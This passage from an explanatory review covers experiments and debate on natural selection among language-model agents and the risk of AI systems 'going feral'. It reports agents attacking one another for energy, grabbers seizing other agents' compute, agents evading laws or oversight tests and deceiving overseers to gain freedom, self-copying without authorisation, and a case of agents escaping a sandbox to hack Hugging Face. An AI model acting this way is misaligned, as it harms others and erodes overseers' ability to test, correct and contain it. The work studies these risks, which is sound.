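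The energy rules also affect what evolves. Jha and colleagues tried several levels of energy supply before choosing 24 units. When the supply was too low, programs ran out of energy before they could copy themselves, and when it was too high, they had no need to cooperate. In one variation, programs with more than 128 units received no free energy, and a new instruction let them give energy away. Losing energy could then help a program by making it eligible for free energy. With a steal size of 16 and the program with more energy always running first, stealing spread through much of the population if the energy for each instruction came from the program that ran it, but sharing spread if the energy came from the owner of the memory that the instruction used.

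Jha and colleagues also excluded theft without waste. If a thief kept all 16 units, it would gain 29 from a peaceful partner, and two thieves would gain 13 each, as much as two peaceful programs. Stealing would no longer leave the pair worse off, so there would be no Prisoner's Dilemma. There would still be a reason to steal, since a peaceful program would lose 3 units to each thief it met. Many resources that software agents use are closer to this case. An hour of processor time does as much work for the agent that seizes it as for its owner, and stolen money keeps its value.

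## What happens when language-model agents are put under selection?

The Z80 programs began as random bytes, so anything they did to one another had to evolve. Agents built on a language model start with dispositions, because the model has learned from text in which people share, bargain, cheat and fight. If such agents are generous or hostile in an experiment, selection may be the cause, or the model may have behaved that way from the start. Knowing the model's initial dispositions helps to tell these explanations apart.

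None of the studies in this section retrains a model between generations, so agents inherit something other than new weights. Pilgrim and colleagues copied and reworded prompts in their market experiment. In the study by Willis and colleagues, a user who imitated another adopted that user's choice of model and instruction. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) passed advice from one generation to the next. In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) wrote a moral type into each agent's prompt and gave its children the same type. In *CoopEval* (2026), whole models compete, and the more successful ones take a larger share of the population.

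In three other simulations, agents can die, and in one they can also reproduce, but they inherit no differences that selection could act on. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) gives parents and offspring the same prompt. In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli, 2026), agents can run out of energy but cannot reproduce. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) tells agents how well others are doing but does not copy strategies between them. These simulations can show how agents behave when resources run short, but not which disposition would spread.

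### Advice passed down ten generations

Vallinder and Hughes used a donor game, a version of the donation game in which agents choose how much of their resources to give. Agents could benefit from their own generosity only through reputation. After each generation, the most successful half of the agents survived. New agents replaced the rest and wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors' advice.

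Each population ran on a single model from 2024. Over ten generations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet populations became more cooperative, GPT-4o populations became less cooperative, and Gemini 1.5 Flash populations showed no reliable change. The Claude agents also made more generous first donations, which affected every later round. Some Claude populations still ended up much richer than others.

In another version, where agents could pay to punish one another, more of the Claude populations improved, although Claude agents punished in only 0.06% of encounters. Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and became much poorer.

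The experiment had no neutral control, so it can't show that selection caused these changes. If Claude tends to write a slightly more generous strategy whenever it reads someone else's advice, donations would rise from one generation to the next even if the survivors were a random half of the population. The opposite tendency could explain the decline in GPT-4o's populations.

### Three dilemmas for groups

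Willis and colleagues studied a larger population and games played in groups instead of pairs. Each of their 512 simulated users had an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini, and told it to act either selfishly or for the group. The models had written the agents' strategies in advance, first in words and then as code. They wrote 512 strategies for each combination of model, instruction and game, or 9,216 in total.

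The agents played three games, each lasting 20 rounds. In every round, a player either cooperated or defected.

- **Public goods game.** Each player keeps one unit or pays it into a common fund. The fund doubles, and all players get an equal share. Everyone ends the round with 2 if all of them pay and with 1 if nobody does. In a group of four, a player gets back 0.5 of the unit it pays in. In a group of 64, it gets back only 0.03.
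- **Collective-risk game.** Each player keeps one unit or pays it towards preventing a disaster. If at least half of them pay, everyone receives 2, including those who kept their unit. Paying therefore benefits a player only when the group is exactly one payment short. If each of the others pays half the time at random, this happens 38% of the time in a group of four and 10% in a group of 64.
- **Common-pool game.** The players harvest a shared stock, such as a forest. A greedy player takes twice as much as a restrained one. If everyone is restrained, the group takes half the stock, and it grows back completely. If only half the players are restrained, a full stock falls to 63% after one round and 42% after two, and it goes on shrinking. If everyone is greedy in the same round, nothing remains to grow back.

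In each generation, users joined random groups, then compared payoffs with other users and used the Fermi rule to decide whether to imitate them. Willis and colleagues measured welfare from 0%, the group's lowest possible total payoff, to 100%, its highest. The table gives averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations.

| Game | Group size | Welfare | Users with the group instruction | Most common combination |
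|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 65% | 40% | Gemini, selfish (27%) |
| Public goods | 64 | 4% | 11% | GPT, selfish (65%) |
| Collective risk | 4 | 57% | 18% | GPT, selfish (38%) |
| Collective risk | 64 | 23% | 9% | GPT, selfish (80%) |
| Common pool | 4 | 91% | 56% | Gemini, for the group (43%) |
| Common pool | 64 | 15% | 19% | Claude, selfish (38%) |

In groups of 64, the selfish instruction dominated and welfare was low in all three games. Welfare in the collective-risk game was 23%, about the same as the 24% a group gets when all 64 players keep their units, so it does not show more cooperation than the 4% in the public goods game. Keeping all the units still yields more than the worst outcome in the collective-risk game, in which 31 players contribute and the group misses the target by one contribution.

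### Why small groups did better

Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups did better in the public goods and common-pool games because some of them contained only agents instructed to act for the group. If half the users give that instruction, about one in 16 random groups of four will contain only such agents, but almost no random groups of 64 will. These uniform groups can earn more than others, which gives users a reason to copy their agents.

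This can't be the whole explanation, because random grouping makes relatedness (r) zero. Agents that always contributed to the public fund would still lose to agents that never did. Under Hamilton's rule, contributing can spread in groups of four only if r is above 1/3.

Reciprocity probably helps too. In the four-player group, Gemini's strategies were closest to a rule of contributing only if all three other players had contributed in the previous round. If one player stops contributing, partners who follow a rule like this soon stop too. In a group of 64, however, one defector barely changes the number of cooperators the others see.

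Willis and colleagues also had each model's strategies play only against one another, in every mix of the two instructions. Welfare depended heavily on the model:

| Model | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Drops sharply when about 40% act for the group | High once about 40% act for the group | High at every group size if all act for the group |
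| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Good even if all are selfish | High once about 50% act for the group | Good for any mix in groups of 4, at most about 50% in groups of 64 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Drops sharply when about 40% act for the group, and nearly 0% with a selfish majority | High once about 45% act for the group | High at every group size if all act for the group |

A selfish instruction doesn't always produce destructive behaviour, so counting instructions alone can wrongly suggest that cooperation has collapsed. When Willis and colleagues raised the strength of selection, β, from 1 to 4, the share of users with the group instruction in small common-pool groups fell from 56% to 12%, but welfare rose from 91% to 94%. Selfish Gemini agents had taken over 87% of the population, and in groups of four they rarely exhausted the stock.

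Large groups did badly at every strength of selection that Willis and colleagues tried. In the public goods game with 64 players, welfare was 19% at a selection strength of β = 0.25 and 1% at β = 4. But the agents could not communicate or make agreements. Users also chose whom to imitate by payoff alone, whereas real customers may stay with a familiar product.

*CoopEval* points to a different outcome when agents have mechanisms that support cooperation, such as contracts. It applied the replicator equation to populations of several models, and with these mechanisms, selection raised the frequency of cooperative outcomes to 90–100%. In a public goods game with contracts, for example, GPT-4o and two other models gradually disappeared from a population that began with equal shares of each model. One of the three, a Qwen model, did progressively worse as the mix of competitors changed.

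Selection can therefore increase cooperation among language-model agents when the rules make cooperation advantageous. The two studies used different models and games, so comparing them doesn't show how much contracts would have helped the groups of 64. Contracts also need someone to enforce them.

### When selection changes a trait nobody pays for

In the games, cooperation directly affected an agent's payoff. Selection can also change a trait that has no effect on payoffs, if that trait tends to occur with one that does. Biologists call these correlated traits. A breeder who selects dogs only for size may also change how long they live.

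In the market where Pilgrim and colleagues charged only for tokens, average token use fell from 309 to 160 per problem and accuracy collapsed to 10%. Agents that wrote less made more mistakes because the model did better at long multiplication when it wrote out the steps.

The Price equation shows why accuracy fell. Suppose that each extra token lowers an agent's relative fitness, w, by a small amount s, and that nothing else affects fitness. Then

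Cov(w, accuracy) = −s × Cov(tokens, accuracy)

If agents that use more tokens are also more accurate, the right-hand side is negative and selection reduces accuracy. The correlation between token use and accuracy was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents in the experiment and 0.78 in the neutral condition, so the link came from the model, not from selection.

The token charge put agents under heavy pressure. An agent that received 100 units per round and used 309 tokens lost 209 units per round and went bankrupt in its fifth. Even at 160 tokens, it would go bankrupt in its 17th round, so the average agent was still losing units when the experiment ended. Token use might have fallen further in a longer run. Some of the prompts that spread told agents to show no reasoning, and one began "You are a silent calculator".

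The evidence for the reverse effect is weaker. In the market that fined agents for mistakes, token use rose from 312 to 443 as accuracy improved. But token use also rose to 383 in the neutral condition. With ten runs per condition, the difference between 443 and 383 could be due to chance.

The same reasoning applies to a cooperative disposition that no customer pays for, although Pilgrim and colleagues did not measure cooperation. Suppose sharers on the company's cluster use extra tokens to read their neighbours' queues before deciding whom to help. A charge on tokens would then select against sharing, even if the company had no objection to it. The same charge would protect sharers if grabbers needed more tokens to plan their thefts. An owner could look for such links in advance by running agents without selection and checking whether sharers cost more or less to run.

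These links can be hard to guess. Pilgrim and colleagues mention earlier research in which training models to write insecure code made them misbehave in unrelated ways, and training them for human approval made them put flattering users ahead of accuracy. Those changes came from training, not from copying some agents more than others. But if traits are linked in similar ways across prompts or models, selecting among them could have equally unexpected side effects.

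### How agents behave when they can die

In the survival simulations, agents need energy or food to stay alive. Masumori and Ikegami put agents on a grid with patches of energy and let them move, share, reproduce or kill another agent for its energy. When energy was plentiful, agents reproduced and shared without being told to do either. To test extreme scarcity, the researchers put two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no more to find. They then repeated the test with a sentence added to the prompt telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game.

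| Model | Trials with an attack | Trials with sharing | Trials with an attack, "game" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 0% |

Three other OpenAI models neither attacked nor shared under the original prompt. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the extra sentence and in one of six with it. If the sentence made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur about 8% of the time. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, and the small Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

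Hansen and colleagues studied five agents, each running on a different model with between 4 and 9 billion parameters. The agents earned energy by answering exam questions and used some for every token they wrote. The largest model used one and a half times as much energy per token as the smallest ones. An agent that ran out of energy stopped working until another agent donated some.

In the main experiment, no agent donated when each was instructed to maximise its own energy. The three small models stayed active for all 30 rounds, while the largest lasted about five. When the agents were instructed to maximise the group's total energy, the agent running on Gemma, one of the small models, spent 29% of its turns donating. Most donations went to the two largest models, which used more energy than they earned. The largest then lasted about ten rounds, but the Gemma agent ran out of energy at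 least once in two of the five runs.

Donating barely increased survival overall. The five agents' average numbers of active rounds add up to 109 out of a possible 150 under the selfish instruction and 112 under the group instruction. Donations mostly helped inefficient agents survive longer while efficient agents survived for less time. If some agents had the group instruction and others the selfish one, donors would lose active rounds while selfish agents could accept their help. An operator who then copied the agents with the most energy would probably copy few donors.

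The same simulation offers a small test of whether deducting energy for each token would select against cooperation. In one version, every model lost the same amount of energy per token, and no agent ran out of energy or donated any. The five agents together used about 459 units of energy per round under the selfish instruction and 456 under the group instruction. Planning for the group therefore took no more tokens than planning selfishly, at least when nobody needed help.

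Agents rarely harmed one another directly in this simulation. When Hansen and colleagues let them cancel the reward for a job at a cost of 10 units, only one agent did so, four times, always under the selfish instruction. Agents with that instruction more often advised several others to attempt the same job, which would split the reward, while planning to do something else themselves.

### Which types survive

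Zhou and colleagues let different types of agent compete through reproduction. The agents ran on GPT-5-mini and played hunter-gatherers who could collect plants, hunt together, share food, rob and fight. Each run began with two agents of each of four types. Universal agents cared about everyone, reciprocal agents about those who cared about others in return, kin-focused agents about relatives, and selfish agents only about themselves. The table shows in how many runs each type survived for 80 steps.

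| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food, types visible | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Zhou and colleagues attribute the differences to how agents judged one another. When food was plentiful, kin-focused agents took advantage of universal agents' help and used what they saved to support their families. When food was scarce, reciprocal agents shared among themselves and shut out free-riders. When types were hidden, reciprocal agents sometimes mistook a cooperative agent for a selfish one, a mistake universal agents could not make because they helped everyone.

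These explanations come partly from reading the agents' reasoning, but the samples are small. A difference between two and three survivals in four runs is weak evidence. With only two founders of each type, one failed hunt could also end a lineage. Zhou and colleagues argue that universal agents do best when judging others is difficult. This fits the runs with hidden types, but reciprocal agents survived more often when there was less time to talk.

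The selfish agents were also at a disadvantage because Zhou and colleagues defined them as parents that never look after their children, and newborns in this world usually need food from a parent to survive. The prompt therefore combined selfishness towards strangers with neglect of offspring, so selection against neglect would remove both. Kin-focused agents also treated strangers only as means to an end, but they fed their children. They survived most often when food was plentiful, and two other models gave the same result. The study is better evidence that selection removes agents that neglect their own copies than that it removes agents that exploit other lineages.

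### Altruists in harsh and rich conditions

Scarcity helped cooperators in some biological models, and Gupta and colleagues tested whether harsh conditions also favor altruistic agents. Their agents shared a stock that regrew slowly in a harsh environment and quickly in a rich one. Each agent decided how much effort to put into harvesting, could punish others at a loss to itself, and voted on a rule for the group. A run ended when the stock collapsed or the first agent starved.

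Gupta and colleagues first used simple programs that copied the strategies of more successful programs, with small mutations. Groups of altruists, which began by harvesting less, lasted longest in the harsh environment. In the rich environment, altruists sometimes harvested too little and starved, and mixed groups did best because their members had a wider variety of strategies to copy.

They then replaced the programs with language-model agents that had either an altruistic starting norm, such as preserving the lake, or a selfish one, such as catching as much as possible. In the harsh environment, the starting norm had no consistent effect across the seven models. Altruistic groups again lasted longer if they ran on Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-4o, but groups on smaller models collapsed early whatever their norm. In the rich environment, smaller models often lasted longer with a selfish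 start, and mixed groups had no general advantage. Gupta and colleagues attribute this last difference from the programs to the lack of strategy copying, since language-model agents tended to stay close to their starting norm.

In a further test with three models, Gupta and colleagues removed the vote, the information about other agents' success, or both. Groups that only voted lasted 27 rounds on average, groups that only saw how others were doing lasted about 18, and groups with neither lasted 16. The overall average of 21 implies that groups with both lasted about 23. Agents that see their peers' success may imitate whoever has just harvested the most, which risks depleting the stock they all depend on, and a shared rule seems to have protected that stock better.

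### Learned from people or produced by selection?

Masumori and Ikegami attribute their agents' behaviour to human writing, which is full of reasoning about survival. Selection within the simulation can't explain the attacks, because the two agents in each scarcity trial had the same prompt and neither had evolved. But human text alone doesn't explain why GPT-4o usually attacked and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually shared, since both models learned from large amounts of it. Differences in the text or in later training may be responsible. The prompt also listed killing another agent as a way to get energy, so the agents did not have to think of it.

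Models may also recognise a game from their training. *CoopEval* found that models did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma and suggests that the game may be especially common in training text. Partly for this reason, Gupta and colleagues hid the payoff rules from their agents, which had to learn from what happened to the stock. An agent that cooperates because it remembers a textbook answer might behave differently in an unfamiliar form of the same dilemma.

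Pilgrim and colleagues separate learning from selection most clearly, because they ran a neutral condition alongside their two markets. An equivalent test for cooperation would let agents help or exploit one another, and would copy the prompts of the highest earners in some populations and prompts chosen at random in others.

Willis and colleagues' results suggest that cooperative habits learned in training may not last under selection. GPT-5.4 Mini wrote public goods strategies that cooperated 67% of the time across all the situations tested when it was told to act for the group, and 9% of the time when it was told to act selfishly. In groups of 64, users increasingly copied the selfish strategies.

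A developer might do more by changing how a model responds to selfish instructions. Gemini's selfish strategies were much more likely than the other models' to cooperate in the first round, and in small groups this helped keep welfare high even after selfish users had taken over. Gemini had no such advantage in groups of 64 in the common-pool game. Willis and colleagues propose testing whether training models to give weight to the group's welfare, or adding an instruction to do so to their default prompts, would change which combinations spread.

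## Are AI systems bred by people or exposed to open competition?

Training a model to care about the group's welfare helps only if people keep copying that model. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety expects competition between companies and between countries to take away people's choice of which models to copy. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that people breed AI systems much as they breed dogs, and can breed them to be tame. In 2026, two biologists and an AI researcher warned in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) that breeding might soon give way to evolution that nobody controls.

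### From competition to selfishness

Hendrycks starts from the premise that AI development meets the conditions for natural selection. Selection occurs if different agents are copied at different rates and the differences between them last. He thinks the differences will last because users want agents that suit their own tasks and groups of different models tend to make better decisions than any single model. He therefore expects many AI systems to improve side by side and thinks one is unlikely to suddenly overtake the rest.

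His next premise is that competition weakens human control, which he illustrates with a story he calls hypothetical. People check an agent's work carefully at first, but they stop after months or years without having to correct it, because checking slows them down. A company whose agent has written advertisements to detailed instructions for a year starts asking it for just a new campaign. Later the company lets agents use bank accounts and hire and fire staff. Firms that hold back lose business to firms that don't. Once power grids and financial systems depend on the agents, they become hard to switch off.

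The last premise is that selection tends to favour selfish traits. Hendrycks compares an agent told never to break the law with one told not to get caught. The second can do everything the first can, and sometimes more. Suppose breaking the law would double an agent's earnings in one job out of 20, and nobody would notice. The second agent then earns 5% more on average. If operators copy agents in proportion to their earnings, such agents grow from 1% to half of the population in about 94 rounds of copying. But if the authorities catch one offence in ten, a fine of more than ten times the gain makes breaking the law a disadvantage, unless the agent can tell which offences will go unnoticed.

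Hendrycks calls an agent selfish if its behaviour helps spread its own information, whatever its motive. Male lions, for example, kill cubs fathered by rivals, which makes the mothers ready to mate sooner, but the lions don't have to intend to spread their genes. These killings account for an estimated quarter of cub deaths. Hendrycks even applies the word to an AI system that automates a task and leaves someone without a job. By this definition, a harmless program that people copy because they like it could also count as selfish, so the label alone is not evidence that a system will seize power.

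Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. A few careful developers could not prevent this, because others would build less altruistic agents that outcompete theirs. The process would also reinforce itself, because selfish agents would persuade their overseers to give them more freedom. He allows that unprecedented global coordination could stop the competition and therefore the selection.

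### Why kinship and reciprocity might not protect people

Copies of one agent can evolve to help each other, and strangers can cooperate when they expect to meet again. According to Boudry and Friederich, Hendrycks doubts that either kind of cooperation would lead AI systems to treat people well once they surpass humans in every kind of thinking.

Kinship can't keep agents helping people, because under Hamilton's rule help spreads only if it goes disproportionately to others with the same disposition. A person doesn't carry an agent's weights or prompt, so helping people does nothing to spread the helper's type. A lineage could therefore help its own copies without helping people at all.

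Reciprocity requires both sides to have something to offer. Even with a partner that plays tit-for-tat, an agent benefits from helping only if the help it gets back is worth more to it than what it gives up. If an agent gives up 1 to help a person, and can do so much for itself that the person's help is worth only 0.9, helping leaves it worse off even if the two are certain to meet again. Hendrycks points out that selfish people still depend on others to get what they want, while AI systems might eventually not depend on people. He compares a group of people and far more capable AI systems to a jury of adults and toddlers.

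But a highly capable agent might also give up very little by helping people. If it gave up only 0.01, even a small favour in return would make helping worthwhile. Reciprocity fails only if the value of people's help falls faster than what the agent gives up to help them. People can also offer more than their labour. As long as they own the computers and decide what runs on them, an agent that loses their goodwill may leave no copies.

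### The domestication reply

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, but they deny that this shows which traits will spread. They use an idea from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who holds that evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. Most computer viruses, for example, are a marginal case, because some spread faster than others but they have no source of mutations. AI development differs from the clearest biological cases in several ways:

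| | Clear case of Darwinian evolution | AI development, according to Boudry and Friederich |
|---|---|---|
| New variation | Mostly small, undirected changes | Often large changes that engineers design |
| Inheritance | From a few parents | Also from other lineages, as developers share improvements |
| Selection | No foresight | People choose with a purpose |

Designed changes and shared improvements don't make evolution safe, because agents that pass on what they have learned can adapt faster than agents that rely on lucky mutations. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes how a language model might predict which functions it needs to survive and replicate, then find and add the code. The reply therefore depends mainly on who does the selecting, which Boudry and Friederich also consider the most important difference.

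Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. AI systems are more fully domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making altered copies of itself and competing with other models in the wild. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to try to weed out systems that show signs of deceit or of seeking dominance. Such traits would then reduce a system's fitness, just as biting people reduces the fitness of most dogs.

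One objection to Hendrycks is that he switches between two meanings of natural selection. The conditions he takes from Lewontin cover every kind of selection, including breeding, but his examples of ruthless animals come from selection without a breeder. In a sense, a cocker spaniel's genes are selfish, because floppy ears induce people to breed more spaniels, but that doesn't make spaniels dangerous. This is a strong objection to any argument that goes directly from Lewontin's conditions to AI systems that seek dominance.

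Domestication is a weaker reason to expect peaceful agents. Boudry and Friederich warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since people can also breed for aggression. Breeders can also produce aggression without intending to. The company with the sharers and grabbers controls every copy on its cluster, so its agents are fully domesticated by this standard. The grabbers still take over because the company rewards earnings without checking how agents obtain them.

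### Does market demand count as domestication?

Buyers help decide which AI systems firms run and improve, though few think of themselves as breeders. Boudry and Friederich accept that many markets meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection and that competition can produce results no company intended. But they argue that market selection still isn't blind, because people choose the products.

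Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which breeders deliberately pursue a trait, from unconscious selection, in which they change a breed without planning to by favouring some animals over others. According to *The concepts of “domestication” and “artificial selection”*, Darwin gave unconscious selection a fundamental role in the history of domestication and thought natural selection inevitably operated even in human-made environments.

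Market demand is therefore a kind of domestication, but it is unconscious for any trait that buyers don't notice. A customer who picks the cheapest agent may also be picking the least careful one, much as accuracy collapsed in the market experiment that charged agents for every token. What happens to grabbers that earn 20% more than sharers depends on who chooses and what they can see:

| Who decides which agents to copy | Basis of the choice | Effect on grabbers |
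|---|---|---|
| A company that tests for grabbing | Behaviour and earnings | They decline if it removes more than one in six |
| A company that reads only its accounts | Earnings | They spread |
| Customers | Price and results | They spread if the losses fall on other people |
| Nobody | Survival and copying | They spread if seized resources pay for more copies |

Customers have good reason to reject an agent that cheats them, but less reason to reject one that saves them money by taking a stranger's processor time. Without laws or liability covering such losses, a market could breed agents that are tame towards their owners and aggressive towards everyone else.

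### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning in PNAS about "evolvable AI", meaning systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. Their abstract, reproduced in the Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. According to the abstract, selfish replication reliably produces cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple ecosystems.

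In Tierra, programs that copied themselves without a human breeder evolved into parasites and cheats. But theft stayed rare among the Z80 programs, which also had no breeder, so exploitation doesn't always take over under open competition. The rules for copying and for using energy matter too.

Boudry wrote a letter to PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral*, and the three authors published a reply alongside it in July. Both sides think that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry calls Darwinian selection a proven mechanism for producing selfish and aggressive creatures. The two sides disagree about how near such evolution is, and about whether AI systems could become dangerous while people are still breeding them.

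Some of the disagreement is over what counts as breeding. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the longer version of his letter, Boudry quotes the three authors' objection that his argument assumes centralised control. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and change them. Users, hobbyists and competitors then all select for different things. The three authors compare this to an ecology. A firm may select for docility, but online platforms may later favour versions that hold people's attention or evade filters, and adversaries may favour versions that attack well.

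Boudry answers that breeding by many people is still breeding. Countless people shaped medieval crops and dog breeds without a central plan. He thinks a variety of breeders makes it less likely that all AI systems will end up selfish, just as dog breeders produced very different dogs. If someone breeds an AI system to be addictive, he blames that person's wish for profit, as he would with cigarettes.

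His comparison with dogs also suggests how AI systems could converge. Breeders disagreed about size and coat, but most needed dogs that wouldn't attack their owners, so tameness became common without a central plan. Shared demands among buyers of AI systems could have the same effect. Most will want obedience, which supports Boudry's view, but many will also want higher profits. Blaming a person for an agent's behaviour also doesn't stop other people from copying the agent.

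### Can breeding itself go wrong?

Farmers have mostly bred animals for traits that don't help the animals escape, such as the taste of their milk. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* argues that AI is different because developers select for cognitive ability, the advantage people rely on to keep control. Thousands of years of breeding made animals easier to control, but breeding for intelligence could make AI systems better at deceiving people and escaping.

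Boudry replies that chess programs have become far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control. He argues that a drive for dominance has to come from deliberate programming or thousands of generations of blind selection. Chess programs are a poor test because they only choose moves on a board, while agents that write code and use the internet have more ways to get around a restriction. In a comment on one of Boudry's later essays, a reader pointed to a case from July 2026 in which agents running on OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The case shows that agents can become harder to contain without evolving through a long history of blind selection, though it doesn't show that they wanted power.

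In their reply, Müller and colleagues argue that people will inevitably have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. Suppose an agent fails badly once in 100,000 tasks. A developer testing it on 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure. If a customer then runs 1,000 copies that each do 1,000 tasks a day, together they will fail about ten times a day.

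Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that this is a risk but notes that breeders chose dogs by appearance and behaviour for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. But a hidden fault in an agent is present in every copy from the first day, whereas one in a puppy affects only that dog and perhaps, years later, some of its descendants.

The three authors warn that control over reproduction will select most strongly for ways to escape it, unless the control is perfect. Suppose the company tests every new agent and deletes the grabbers it finds. If the test catches 30% of grabbers, a grabber leaves 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84 surviving copies for each one that a sharer leaves, and grabbers decline. If the test catches only 10% of a variant of grabber, that variant leaves 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08 and spreads, so the company ends up breeding grabbers that pass its test.

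Boudry and Friederich discuss a related objection, that an AI system could realise what people are selecting for and hide its real aims. They reply that a system that hides selfish aims must already have them, so the objection may assume what it sets out to prove. For deception to count as Darwinian, each generation would have to become slightly more selfish without developers stopping the trend, and Boudry and Friederich know of no convincing reason to expect this. The company's test is one way this could happen. No grabber needs to know about the test, as long as some happen to pass it more often and their copies inherit whatever makes them pass.

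Boudry expects developers to notice when a model misbehaves. AI companies, he says, then retrain it and select against the behaviour in later releases. In his view, much apparent deception by language models is imitation of human writing, and a model put in a story about a rogue AI will play the part. He adds in *What Does AI Want?* that a deployed model's future spread does not depend on whether it deceives anyone. That is false wherever operators copy the agents with the best results and deception improves those results. A company can still keep grabbers out with an imperfect test, but only if the test catches more than one in six of every variant, so the company has to improve it as new variants appear.

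### How near is uncontrolled evolution?

The two sides classify the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program for improving AI agents that write code, differently. It picks an agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a new version and tests that version on coding problems. Better coders are also better at writing the next versions. According to Boudry, the three authors think that such techniques are "edging closer" to an ecosystem. He replies that people chose the coding tests, which largely determine which agents leave offspring, and that no agent reproduces in the wild.

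Boudry is right that this is breeding, but the system selects for coding skill, and he describes no selection for tameness. That makes it a clear example of the kind of breeding that worries the three authors.

An ecosystem is becoming more technically feasible. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which current AI systems copied themselves, in some cases without authorisation. They accept that this ability did not evolve, but they think it makes a move to the ecosystem scenario possible.

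Boudry doesn't think current techniques are bringing AI to the verge of uncontrolled evolution, but he finds it plausible that some systems will eventually "go feral", by accident or through deliberate release. He agrees that they would be hard to eradicate, since attempts to delete them would select for copies that avoid deletion, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. But he disputes that this would be the end of the world, because defenders have fought computer viruses for decades without a true catastrophe, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He expects tame AI systems to help hunt the feral ones.

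According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the three authors argue that people and AI systems share resources, so an efficient self-copying system would sooner or later divert some that people need to survive. The system wouldn't have to attack anyone. The history of computer viruses offers limited comfort, because most viruses don't change unless a person rewrites them. A population of agents that rewrote their own code could adapt to each new defence.

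Escaped agents might stay docile for a while if people had bred them for docility. A reader of Boudry's essay on the brooms observed that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because they descend from animals that people bred. How long the agents' docility lasted would depend on how much it reduced their fitness. If docile agents had a 10% disadvantage per generation, they would fall from 99% of the population to 1% in about 87 generations. That would take roughly two centuries in dogs, but less than four days in software with one generation per hour.

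Selection that people don't control could still be deliberate. Boudry and Friederich suggest that intelligent AI systems might plan their own evolution and choose which traits to keep. Such systems could preserve cooperation or breed it out.

Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle from the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible damage. They say that if some experts think society could collapse, people must prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Boudry objects that the principle gives too little weight to the harm of going without a technology. He blames it for tens of thousands of deaths from air pollution that nuclear power could have prevented. He also thinks the debate needs more input from biologists, psychologists and others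 who study what it means for a creature to have goals, although Müller's team of three includes two evolutionary biologists.

Boudry and the three authors are closer in practice than this exchange suggests, because Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild. But that ban would still allow people to breed AI systems for ability. The three authors want much stricter limits, with all reproduction under central human control that is "absolute and complete". It is hard to see how anyone could impose that control on models whose weights are already public.

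### Measuring how evolvable a system is

A regulator can't act on the difference between breeding and an ecosystem without a way to tell when a system is moving from one to the other. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose an "evolvability risk assessment", which would look at a whole system of agents, including its tools and memory, as well as the model. It would cover at least five properties, which the company's cluster has to different degrees:

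| Property | What an assessor would look for | The company's cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | Agents that copy themselves or start new instances | No, the company makes the copies |
| Inheritance | Prompts, memories, tools or code that persist | Yes |
| Variation | Rewriting, further training, merging or self-modification | Two versions at the start, and no new ones |
| Selection | Rewards, test scores, market performance or survival | Yes, through earnings |
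| Access to the outside world | Browsers, cloud computing, robots or company systems | Only the cluster's processor slots |

Rana and Singh would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep records of each lineage, including its prompts, memories, tools and merged models. They would allow release only under fixed conditions. For example, agents could not acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision, and developers would have to pass shutdown tests set in advance and be able to revoke each variant.

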